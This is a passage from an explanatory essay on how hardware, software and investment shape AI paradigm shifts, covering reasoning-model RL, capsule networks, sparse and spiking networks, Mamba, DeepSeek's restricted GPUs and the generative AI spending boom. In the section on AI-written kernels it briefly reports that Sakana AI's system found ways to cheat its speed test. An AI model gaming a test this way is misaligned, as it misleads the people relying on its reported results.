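The share of compute that goes to RL is hard to establish, because most companies publish little about it. Epoch AI's estimates for early models vary enormously:

| Model | RL compute (FLOP) | Share of pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Phi-4-reasoning | less than 10²⁰ | less than 0.01% |
| Nvidia Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ | less than 1% |
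| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |

The two smallest figures are poor guides to the cost of inventing the method, because Microsoft and Nvidia first trained their models on reasoning written by o3-mini and R1. The estimate for R1 is probably too high because it assumes about 2 trillion generated tokens, while DeepSeek's published length limits would have allowed R1-Zero to generate at most about 0.2 trillion. DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 is about 5% of Epoch AI's $6 million estimate for pre-training.

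RL's share has probably risen a lot since then. OpenAI said it used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, almost certainly referring to the RL stage, and released o3 four months after o1. Epoch AI calculated that at that rate, RL compute would match that of the largest training runs by 2026 and could then grow only as fast as total compute. Evidence from 2026 is less direct. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the best share for RL in a 20-million-parameter chess model rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, still predicted that RL would not take up a sizable share of spending until 2026 or 2027, and that progress would slow when it did.

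AI capabilities improved faster from about the time reasoning models appeared. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released. If that date is right, reasoning models cannot have started the acceleration. However, a trend line that can change slope but not jump may place the change too early when scores rise suddenly.

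Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several ways of fitting trends to four measures of AI capabilities. On three of them, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted best and showed a sudden jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on machine learning tasks that allow five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

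The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Companies began to use more compute per answer at the same time as they expanded RL, so the two effects cannot be separated in the data. By September 2026, Epoch AI put the ECI's growth at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

### A new paradigm or an extension?

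Amodei called RL for reasoning a "new paradigm", and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) described it as an additional one. In both cases, the term refers to a new way to turn compute into performance. Before 2024, companies improved performance mainly by training larger models on more text. With reasoning models, they could also use more compute for RL or let the model write more before answering. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling its method "differ substantially" from those of pre-training.

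The opposing view is that RL mostly brings out abilities the model already has. DeepSeek's base model was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning and some answers written by OpenAI's models. Its training data ended in July 2024, before o1-preview was released, so it could not have learned the style of OpenAI's reasoning models from the web. But it could already write plausible solutions for RL to select from.

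Researchers test this view by comparing pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If RL only makes a model choose its good solutions more reliably, pass@1 should rise but pass@*k* should not rise much when *k* is large. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models matched or beat their RL-trained versions when given enough attempts. Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued that year that RL combines existing skills into new ones.

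Both effects occurred in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments. RL steadily improved pass@1, but pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models. On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model was already likely to play. On hard ones, it sometimes led the model to play correct moves it had almost never played before, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Chess offers few possible moves at each turn, so the balance between the two effects could be different for language.

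RL added a stage to the dominant method without replacing it, so it does not meet the definition of a paradigm shift used here, whether or not it creates new abilities. Researchers did change which problems they worked on, since problems with an automatic check became more attractive, and o1 and R1 gave them new examples to imitate. But they kept the transformer, backpropagation and pre-training, and reasoning models depend on all three. Very few researchers had to give up what they were doing, so RL's short lag is a weak comparison with the decades that neural networks needed.

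## AI designs that today's chips run badly

Unlike reasoning models, some designs run badly on the chips that companies already own. Hooker argued in 2020 that the hardware lottery was continuing, because chips built for deep learning make it "far more costly to stray from accepted building blocks". If she is right, some current designs should achieve more per operation than their rivals but lose to them because they run slowly on these chips.

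### Capsule networks

Each unit in a convolutional network outputs one number, which represents how strongly a feature is present. Most such networks also summarise small regions of the image and discard the exact positions of features. A network may therefore recognise a face even when the nose and mouth have swapped places.

In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), Sabour, Frosst and Hinton replaced single units with capsules, which are groups of units that output a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that an object is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and size.

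Suppose capsule *i* has detected a nose. It multiplies its output by a learned matrix to predict the output of every capsule *j* in the next layer, such as one for faces and one for houses. Call this prediction *p*ᵢⱼ. A procedure called routing by agreement then decides how much each prediction counts. It starts with a score *b*ᵢⱼ of 0 for every pair of capsules and turns the scores into weights *c*ᵢⱼ with softmax, so that each lower capsule's weights add up to 1. The higher capsule adds up the weighted predictions:

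*s*ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ·*p*ᵢⱼ

A "squashing" function shrinks this sum to a length below 1 without changing its direction:

*v*ⱼ = ‖*s*ⱼ‖²/(1 + ‖*s*ⱼ‖²) · *s*ⱼ/‖*s*ⱼ‖

Finally, the program multiplies *p*ᵢⱼ by *v*ⱼ, entry by entry, adds up the products and adds the total to *b*ᵢⱼ. If the nose capsule's total is 1 for the face capsule and −1 for the house capsule, its weight for the face rises from 50% to 88%. The program usually repeats the process three times. When the nose, mouth and eyes all predict the same face, a rise in one's weight for the face helps raise the others' weights for it.

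Sabour and colleagues reported state-of-the-art accuracy on the MNIST digits, and did considerably better than a convolutional network on digits that overlapped heavily.

Routing suits GPUs poorly because it produces a lot of temporary data. In a typical digit-recognition network, each of 1,152 lower capsules makes a separate prediction for each of 10 higher ones. Each prediction is 16 four-byte numbers, so a batch of 100 images produces about 74 megabytes. The Nvidia P100 has only 5.3 megabytes of storage on the chip, so it has to keep fetching the predictions from its main memory. Larger batches do not help, because every image has its own predictions, whereas in an ordinary layer all the images in a batch share the same weights.

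In *Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) profiled 12 small capsule networks. Routing took 75% of the running time on average. During routing, the GPU used only 39% of its arithmetic capacity, while its load and store units were at 86%. Zhang and colleagues designed a system that does the routing inside the memory chips, and estimated that it would run the networks 2.4 times as fast.

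If routing takes 75% of the time, even a chip that did it instantly would make the network only four times as fast. Ordinary GPUs, improving at the rate Cireşan and colleagues estimated for the years before 2010, would have provided the same speedup in two or three years.

### What Barham and Isard found

The handicap was more serious for larger capsule networks. Barham and Isard (2019) argue in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* that machine learning software has become very good at running established models and makes new ones harder to explore. De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning with Capsules* that Barham and Isard's capsule model needed about a quarter of the operations and a sixteenth of the parameters of their convolutional network. The capsule model still ran significantly slower in both TensorFlow and PyTorch, the main deep learning frameworks,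 and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes.

In GPU programming, a kernel is a routine that runs on the chip, unrelated to the kernels of support vector machines. Engineers spend months optimising kernels for a few common operations, and the frameworks pass most of the work to them. A researcher who invents a new operation has to write a kernel by hand, use a compiler to generate one, or build the operation out of existing kernels.

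Barham and Isard tried the alternatives. They tested one compiler on an ordinary two-dimensional convolution, and after an hour of searching, its program was still about eight times slower than it should have been. In another test, the compiler Tensor Comprehensions took about 17 minutes to produce a GPU program faster than a hand-written one, and a whole network may need many such programs. Building capsules out of existing operations was the easiest and fastest option, although it copied and rearranged about 100 times as much data as necessary.

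This is good evidence that software held back an unusual design, but not that the design was better than its rivals. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested 121 versions of the original capsule network on distorted digits and small photographs, so hardware was much less of an obstacle. They did not find the part-whole hierarchy that capsules were supposed to build, with different routes for different images. In the middle layers of one network, capsules sent their output to nearly the same places whatever the image showed. Only about six of the 16 capsules in its fourth layer were still active after training, because the error signal faded as it passed back through the layers.

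The best capsule network that Mitterreiter and colleagues cite identified 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly with a single guess, about the same as AlexNet in 2012. Convolutional networks and transformers had reached 90%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the capsule result dates from 2019, while the others are later and came from far larger training runs. But other researchers they cite found that deeper capsule networks were no more accurate, and that removing routing could improve a network's performance on distorted images.

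Capsules are therefore a weak example of a good idea that lost the hardware lottery. Faster experiments might have helped someone find a version that worked, but researchers did keep trying. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that the number of capsule papers per year had levelled off by 2022, but the number at leading conferences was still rising.

### Sparse networks

Many weights in a trained network are so close to zero that removing them hardly changes its answers. Unstructured pruning removes such weights wherever they occur. In principle, a network without 90% of its weights needs a tenth of the operations, but the remaining weights are scattered, so the program has to store each one's position and fetch inputs from scattered places in memory. GPUs handle this badly because they work best on solid blocks of numbers.

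In 2020 Trevor Gale and colleagues wrote kernels for sparse networks that reached 27% of the peak single-precision speed of an Nvidia V100. They made two kinds of network 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast without losing accuracy. At 27% of peak speed, a sparse kernel beats an ordinary kernel running at peak speed only if it skips more than 73% of the weights. The V100 also has separate units for matrix multiplication, which do about eight times as many operations per second at lower precision. To beat those units at their peak, the sparse kernel would have to skip about 97% of the weights. Specialised hardware thus made it harder for unusual designs to compete, although real programs fall short of peak speed.

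Hooker expected the next few generations of chips to correct the bias against sparse networks. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, partly did so by doubling its peak speed when two out of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Pruning has to follow this pattern, so a network that could lose 90% of its weights gains no more speed than one that could lose half. Mixture-of-experts models have been much more successful because they skip whole blocks of weights and leave the rest as ordinary matrices.

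Even without pruning, the number of operations a network needs can be a poor guide to its speed. Lavin (2024) found that EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks designed to save operations, used only 5–8% of the arithmetic capacity of an Nvidia A5000. Lavin then designed a network together with "fused" kernels, which carry out several steps at once and keep the intermediate results on the chip. This network used 47–55% of the capacity, so it could do at least about six times as many operations as EfficientNet in the same time.

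### Spiking networks and neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain. They run spiking networks, in which a unit accumulates input over time and sends a brief pulse when the total crosses a threshold. The chip computes only when a pulse arrives, and it keeps memory close to the processing units. If 5% of the units fire at each time step, the chip can skip the other 95%. But a spiking network may need many steps to process one image, and after 20 steps at 5% activity it has processed as many connections as a conventional network of the same size does in one pass. The remaining advantage comes from using less energy per operation and moving less data.

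Researchers in this field have the machines their idea needs, which Babbage did not, so they can test it directly. In 2016 Steven Esser and colleagues at IBM ran convolutional networks adapted to the company's TrueNorth chip. The networks processed 1,200 to 2,600 images per second on 25 to 275 milliwatts, far less power than a desktop GPU uses. Their accuracy approached but did not surpass the best results of the time on eight datasets.

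In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a small language model that avoids matrix multiplication to Intel's Loihi 2 chip. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as transformers on a small GPU for portable devices, with half the energy use. Both the model and the chip differed, so it is unclear which produced the gain. It is also unclear whether the gain would hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

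So far, these experiments support using neuromorphic chips to save energy in small devices. They do not show that spiking networks would learn better than transformers if suitable hardware were widely available. Part of the difficulty is the training method, which a chip cannot improve. A spiking unit either fires or does not, so its output has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation then gets no useful error signal, and researchers have to substitute an artificial slope.

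### How Mamba came to use matrix multiplication

State-space models illustrate a different outcome, in which researchers changed an idea until it suited the chip. Like an LSTM, such a model reads text in order and keeps a memory of fixed size. In simplified form, the memory after word *t* is

*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ·*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ

where *a*ₜ sets how much old memory to keep and *b*ₜ is new information. In Mamba, a state-space design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, both depend on the current word. Neither depends on the previous output, as an LSTM's gates do, so Mamba can combine steps before it knows the earlier memory. Two steps give

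*h*₂ = *a*₂*a*₁·*h*₀ + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

which has the same form as one step. A computer can combine neighbouring pairs of words, then pairs of pairs, and cover 1,024 words in ten rounds.

A fixed-size memory is most useful when the model generates text. A transformer stores the keys and values of every earlier word, so its memory use grows as the text gets longer, while Mamba's stays the same.

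The first version of Mamba did not use the GPU's matrix units much. On an A100, those units can do 312 trillion operations per second, compared with 19.5 trillion for the ordinary ones. In 2024 Dao and Gu therefore simplified the design in Mamba-2. The original model had a separate *a*ₜ for each entry in its memory. Mamba-2 uses one value for a whole block of entries, so the program can take it outside the sum and calculate the effect of each earlier word as

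(*C*ₜ·*B*ₛ) · *a*ₛ₊₁ · … · *a*ₜ

Here *B*ₛ controls how the model stores word *s*, *C*ₜ controls what it reads at word *t*, and the remaining factors reduce the influence of older words. The products *C*ₜ·*B*ₛ form a table much like the one for queries and keys in a transformer, so the matrix units can compute it. Dao and Gu reported that the main layer became two to eight times faster. In exchange, the model has less control over what each memory entry forgets.

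Mamba-2 still used the chip badly when writing text. According to *Mamba-3* (2026), Mamba does about 2.5 operations for each byte it moves, while an Nvidia H100 needs about 295 to keep its matrix units busy, so the model uses less than 1% of the chip's arithmetic capacity at this stage. The figure is 2.5 because the program does five operations for each two-byte memory entry. It multiplies the old value by *a*ₜ, calculates the new information and adds it, then multiplies and adds again to produce the output.

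One form of Mamba-3 combines several inputs and outputs in each memory update. With four of each, adding the new information takes eight operations per memory entry and computing the output takes another eight, so the total rises from 5 to 17 while the memory stays the same size. That is 8.5 operations per byte, still far below 295. In a data centre, the extra operations add almost no time because the arithmetic units would otherwise be waiting for data.

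*The Hyperscale Lottery* (2026) compares the three versions of Mamba and concludes that the later ones sacrifice efficiency on small devices. Mamba-2 was still modestly faster than Mamba-1 on such devices, because it needed fewer operations to update its memory. Mamba-3's extra operations help when a data centre serves many users at once but slow down a device that serves one. The slowdown is greatest in small models. Halving a model's width quarters the work in its large matrices but only halves the work of updating its memory, so the updates take up a larger share of the time. These comparisons rely partly on theoretical limits rather than measurements of finished devices.

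Some of Mamba-1's handicap may come from software. *Campaign Diagrams* (2026) divides Mamba-1's computation into 24 phases and finds that memory bandwidth is the main limit when the chip runs them separately. Fusing the phases into eight groups could substantially reduce memory traffic. This saving is also calculated, and Gu and Dao had already written a fused kernel for Mamba-1.

Mamba's history suggests that hardware now changes designs more than it delays them. Mamba-2 appeared about half a year after the original, and companies including AI21 Labs and IBM have released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Mamba has failed to replace attention partly for a reason unrelated to chips. Its fixed-size memory cannot hold an exact copy of an arbitrarily long text, whereas a transformer can look up any earlier word. However, Mamba is an unrepresentative example, because ideas that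 nobody could rewrite as matrix multiplication are much less likely to become well known.

### How lock-in works

Lock-in occurs when existing chips, software and skills make the current method hard to leave. In AI, it begins with the time it takes to develop a chip. Hooker cites an estimate that new hardware is economically viable only if its use lasts more than three years. Since designing a chip takes another two or three, a manufacturer has to predict what researchers will still be running five or six years later. This makes matrix multiplication a safer choice than a design with two promising papers.

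In a post for SIGARCH, ACM's computer architecture group, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind write that researchers adapt to existing hardware by rewriting a problem as a series of matrix multiplications, which immediately gives them access to decades of work on compilers and chips. Manufacturers then see even more demand for matrix multiplication. By contrast, few people use alternative hardware without good software, and few write software for it until it has users.

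CUDA strengthens this effect because Nvidia officially supports it only on its own chips. A competitor has to offer both a fast processor and comparable kernels that customers trust.

Even established designs have problems with this software. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 problem reports from seven widely used kernel libraries. In 52% of them, the software failed to install, load or compile, so the user could not run the kernel. In one case, a program stopped because the library had no implementation for a group size of three. A researcher who meets such an error can write a new kernel or, usually much more easily, change the design to a supported size. The study excluded requests for new features, so it gives little evidence of how often a design has no suitable kernel at all.

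Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also present the case against worrying about lock-in. Matrix multiplication may have become dominant on merit, because the methods that use it keep improving as people add compute. If everyone uses similar hardware, each improvement helps the whole field, and new ideas compete under the same conditions. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this view for text, since the transformer beat the LSTM per operation, a comparison that excludes the GPU's speed advantage. But a design that needs a different chip is still at a disadvantage when everyone uses similar hardware. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg prefer to make the dominant chips more flexible, as GPU makers did before AlexNet.

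### DeepSeek's restricted GPUs

It is usually hard to tell how a chip influenced a design, because nearly every laboratory has similar chips. American export controls created an exception. To comply with them, Nvidia sold Chinese companies the H800, a version of the H100 that did AI arithmetic at about the same speed but had slower connections between chips. The main link between GPUs in one machine carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

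DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs and published an unusually detailed account of how it adapted to their limits. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that selects eight of 256 sub-networks for each token in most of its layers. The sub-networks were spread across several machines, so the GPUs constantly exchanged data. Connections between machines were about three times slower than those within one, so DeepSeek limited each token to sub-networks on at most four machines. It also reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processor groups for communication and wrote low-level code to control them.

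The limit of four machines is clear evidence that hardware influences design, since nothing about language requires it. The effect of the export controls is less clear. Connections between machines are slower than those within them on unrestricted hardware too, and American companies also use mixture-of-experts models and low-precision arithmetic to save money. DeepSeek had more reason than most companies to look for a different paradigm, but the restrictions only changed how it built a transformer.

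DeepSeek's engineers also published recommendations for future chips. Manufacturers are more likely to listen to a company that trains leading models than to someone with an untested design.

### AI-written kernels

Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. If kernels took less work to write, researchers could test part of that question, because they could at least remove the software handicap.

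AI systems have begun to write kernels. In early 2025 Anne Ouyang and colleagues introduced KernelBench, a set of 250 programming tasks. The best models produced a correct kernel as fast as PyTorch's own on fewer than 20% of them. Models have since become much better at programming, so that figure is mainly a baseline. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important kernel for training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%.

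AlphaEvolve's result shows that automatic optimisation also helps the designs that already dominate. Unusual designs should gain more, because engineers have left more room to improve them. An eightfold handicap like the one in Barham and Isard's compiler test could keep researchers from recognising a good idea, while a 23% handicap probably would not.

Checking that a kernel works correctly is also difficult. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the originals, then admitted that its system had found ways to cheat the test. Gao and colleagues found that developers' current methods often fail to catch numerical errors in low-precision kernels. A researcher who tries a new design with a faulty kernel may conclude that the design does not work.

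Better kernels also cannot change the chip, so a program that does 2.5 operations per byte will leave most of an H100 idle however well an AI system writes it. The capsule network is a more promising test, because much of its handicap came from software that moved 100 times as much data as necessary. If someone generated good kernels for it and trained it on ImageNet at the scale of modern convolutional networks, the result would show whether the obstacle Barham and Isard described mattered more than the objections Mitterreiter and colleagues raised.

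## The generative AI boom since 2022: money, adoption and the next shift

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies have since spent far more on AI than in any earlier boom. Most of the money has gone to transformers and the chips that run them. This spending could delay the next paradigm shift by drawing researchers and hardware towards one method, or bring it forward because people with other ideas can now test them with far more computing power than neural network researchers had in the 1990s.

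### Spending and revenue

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how much Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend on buildings and equipment. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, about three times the 2024 total. Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, but most goes on chips and data centres.

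Three of the four now spend more than their businesses bring in. According to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, Amazon, Google's parent company and Meta had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, down from plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. They have borrowed to cover the gap. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest data-centre companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027.

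The laboratories that train the leading models have much smaller revenues, but their revenues have grown very fast. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and it made an operating loss of $567 million.

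OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. Axios reported in late September that OpenAI's annual revenue rate was close to $70 billion, but OpenAI's finance chief later put it at just under $50 billion. The rate then stopped growing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, puts it at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's forecast for the quarter. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify the report.

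Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, most of it on computing, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $750 billion by the end of the decade. At current rates, these sums equal about 13 years of revenue for Anthropic and 15 years for OpenAI. Both companies are therefore counting on several more years of rapid growth.

### Why larger projects take longer

Epoch AI argues that the growth of computing power will slow because larger projects have longer lead times. A lead time is the period between planning a new model and deploying it. It depends on what a laboratory has to buy or build first:

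| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

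Investors do not know how much a model trained with a thousand times more compute would earn, so Epoch AI expects them to expand in steps and check the returns after each one. It estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time for a step, which makes investors wait longer before paying for the next. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

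The estimate of a year per tenfold increase is rough. It fits the table, where the lead time rises by about four years as the investment grows nearly 2,000-fold. But Epoch AI treats eight months as its main figure, and four months as plausible, when it discusses the uncertainties. Some companies also build unusually fast. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

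Spending had not slowed by the autumn of 2026, but buyers faced delays. Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Anthropic told investors that computing power costs much more when bought at short notice than under its multi-year contracts, as expected when new supply takes years to build. However, laboratories that commit hundreds of billions of dollars in advance are not waiting for returns in the way Epoch AI assumed.

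Electricity is one of the main constraints. Colossus, the largest AI data centre when Epoch AI wrote about lead times, needed about 300 megawatts. By September 2026, Epoch AI ranked its successor, Colossus 2, first at about 946 megawatts. Local opposition can add to delays. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that American voters backed limits on data centres in November.

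Memory chips have also been in heavy demand. The share price of the memory maker Micron nearly quadrupled in three months, then fell by more than half, according to Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains*. Share prices reflect expectations as well as shortages, so this is only indirect evidence about supply.

Epoch AI expects slower growth in compute to mean fewer or smaller experiments, and therefore fewer new algorithms. This matters most for ideas that work only at a very large scale, but many important ideas did not need that scale. A single GPU running at the speed of those that trained R1-Zero could, in principle, do all the arithmetic for training AlexNet in half an hour and for training the base transformer in less than four hours. A small team could therefore discover a comparable design even if the largest data centres stopped growing.

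### How many firms use AI

Surveys of business use give very different answers:

| Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| US businesses, November 2025 | 17.3% |
| US businesses, early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US businesses with at least 250 employees, average of the six fortnightly surveys to early October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Executives at American, British, German and Australian firms | 69% |
| Graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses | 86% |

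The first three figures come from a US Census Bureau survey of whether businesses used AI in the past two weeks. The totals are from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and the breakdown by business size is from Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Most American businesses are small, so small businesses dominate the totals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of the workforce.

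The wording of the question also has a large effect. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said they used it. The bureau then asked about "any" business function, and by February 2026 about 30% of those firms said yes. In October 2026 it replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, so later results may not be comparable either.

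AI use rose slowly at first under the broader question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate between 17% and 20% from December to early May, so most of the year's growth came later. Firms have predicted their AI use fairly well. Federal Reserve economists (2026) note that at the start of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and about that many did.

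Few businesses use AI intensively. More than half of the businesses using AI in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* had introduced it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 69% figure in the table, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives. They used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In the Goldman Sachs survey described in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), only 15% of businesses had fully built AI into their main operations.

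McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that saw any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%.

### Electric motors and factories

Economists have seen a successful invention produce small gains before. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David studied how American factories switched from steam to electricity. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1899 and did not supply half until around 1920.

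In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. The first factories to use electricity often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept everything else. This saved some fuel but changed little about the work. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant building a new factory, and many old ones were still worth using.

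Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and David calculated that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of the rise. Engineers had accepted electric motors long before, so they had little to do with the delay in factories. Slow adoption by industry therefore does not mean that researchers are slow to change their methods.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply David's argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the changes people and organisations make to use those products. Organisations have to reorganise work, train staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes, and in fields such as medicine they also need evidence that a product is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI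 to transform the economy over decades, even if the methods improve quickly. They accept that many people have tried chatbots but consider hours of use a better measure of adoption than the number of users.

Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, responded in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that individual workers start using AI without waiting for their employers to reorganise. They also thought the comparison with earlier technologies no longer holds if AI can do AI research, because a laboratory can use its own models long before the rest of the economy does.

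The evidence so far supports parts of both arguments. The share of American businesses using AI rose by seven percentage points in eleven months, much faster than electric motors spread, partly because a chatbot needs no new building. The executives reported little effect on productivity, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. AI companies are an exception. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

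Slow adoption can still reduce funding for research when companies have borrowed heavily on the assumption that adoption will be fast. The factory owners David describes could take twenty years to rebuild because nobody had borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars expecting them to do it in five.

### How the boom could delay a shift

Research had begun to concentrate on deep learning before ChatGPT. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) used the abstracts of AI preprints to measure how widely research was spread across topics, and found that this diversity had stopped growing in the years before 2020. Papers with authors from private companies were less diverse in topic than academic ones and were cited more. Company researchers specialised in methods that needed a lot of data and computing power.

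This study is good evidence that companies and universities choose different topics, but it does not show that companies caused the overall stagnation. Researchers may have concentrated on deep learning because it worked better. The data also end before the current boom, at a time when companies had much less money to offer researchers who worked on language models.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect unfashionable ones, and they give the long neglect of neural networks as an example. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three authors, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the success of larger models had led everyone to do the same thing, and that there were now more AI companies than ideas. Sutskever has an interest in this view because he runs a laboratory that is trying to compete with those companies, but he also helped build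 the approach he was criticising.

The concentration matters only if language models have limits that another method could overcome. LeCun has argued for years that they do. One of his arguments is that small errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

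With *e* = 0.1%, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens. For 8,793 tokens, the average length of DeepSeek-R1's answers to a set of competition problems, it is less than 0.02%. But R1 solved 61.8% of those problems, so its serious errors must have been much rarer than one in a thousand tokens, or it must have corrected many of them. Reinforcement learning rewards models for checking their work, so this objection is much weaker than it was before reasoning models.

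LeCun's other main argument is that text describes the physical world too poorly for a system to learn from it what children learn by seeing. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send about 2 megabytes per second to the brain. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. He thinks children learn from this visual data how objects move and what happens when someone pushes them. Critics reply that most of what the eyes send is repetitive, so counting bytes exaggerates how much a child learns from it. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason.

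LeCun wants to train "world models" that predict what will happen next in a scene. One way to do this is to predict every pixel of the next part of a video, but many details, such as the movement of leaves, are impossible to predict. His design instead uses an encoder, *E*, a network that turns a piece of video into a shorter list of numbers. A second network, *P*, predicts the list for the later piece, *y*, from the list for the earlier piece, *x*. Training reduces

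‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*(*y*)‖²,

so the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict. It could also cheat by giving the same list for every video, which would make the error zero. Designers therefore add a rule that forces different videos to produce different lists.

A world model of this kind uses neural networks, backpropagation and matrix multiplication, so existing GPUs run it well. Chips are a serious obstacle only for designs that GPUs run badly. If this kind of world model replaced language models, the shift would probably be about as deep as the one to the transformer. The concentration of money on language models could slow that shift by drawing away people who might otherwise work on it.

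### How the boom could hasten one

Investors in the boom have also funded some of these alternatives. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build world models. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to train systems on their own experience instead of human text. These investments are tiny compared with spending on data centres, on which the four largest companies spend $1 billion about every eleven hours.

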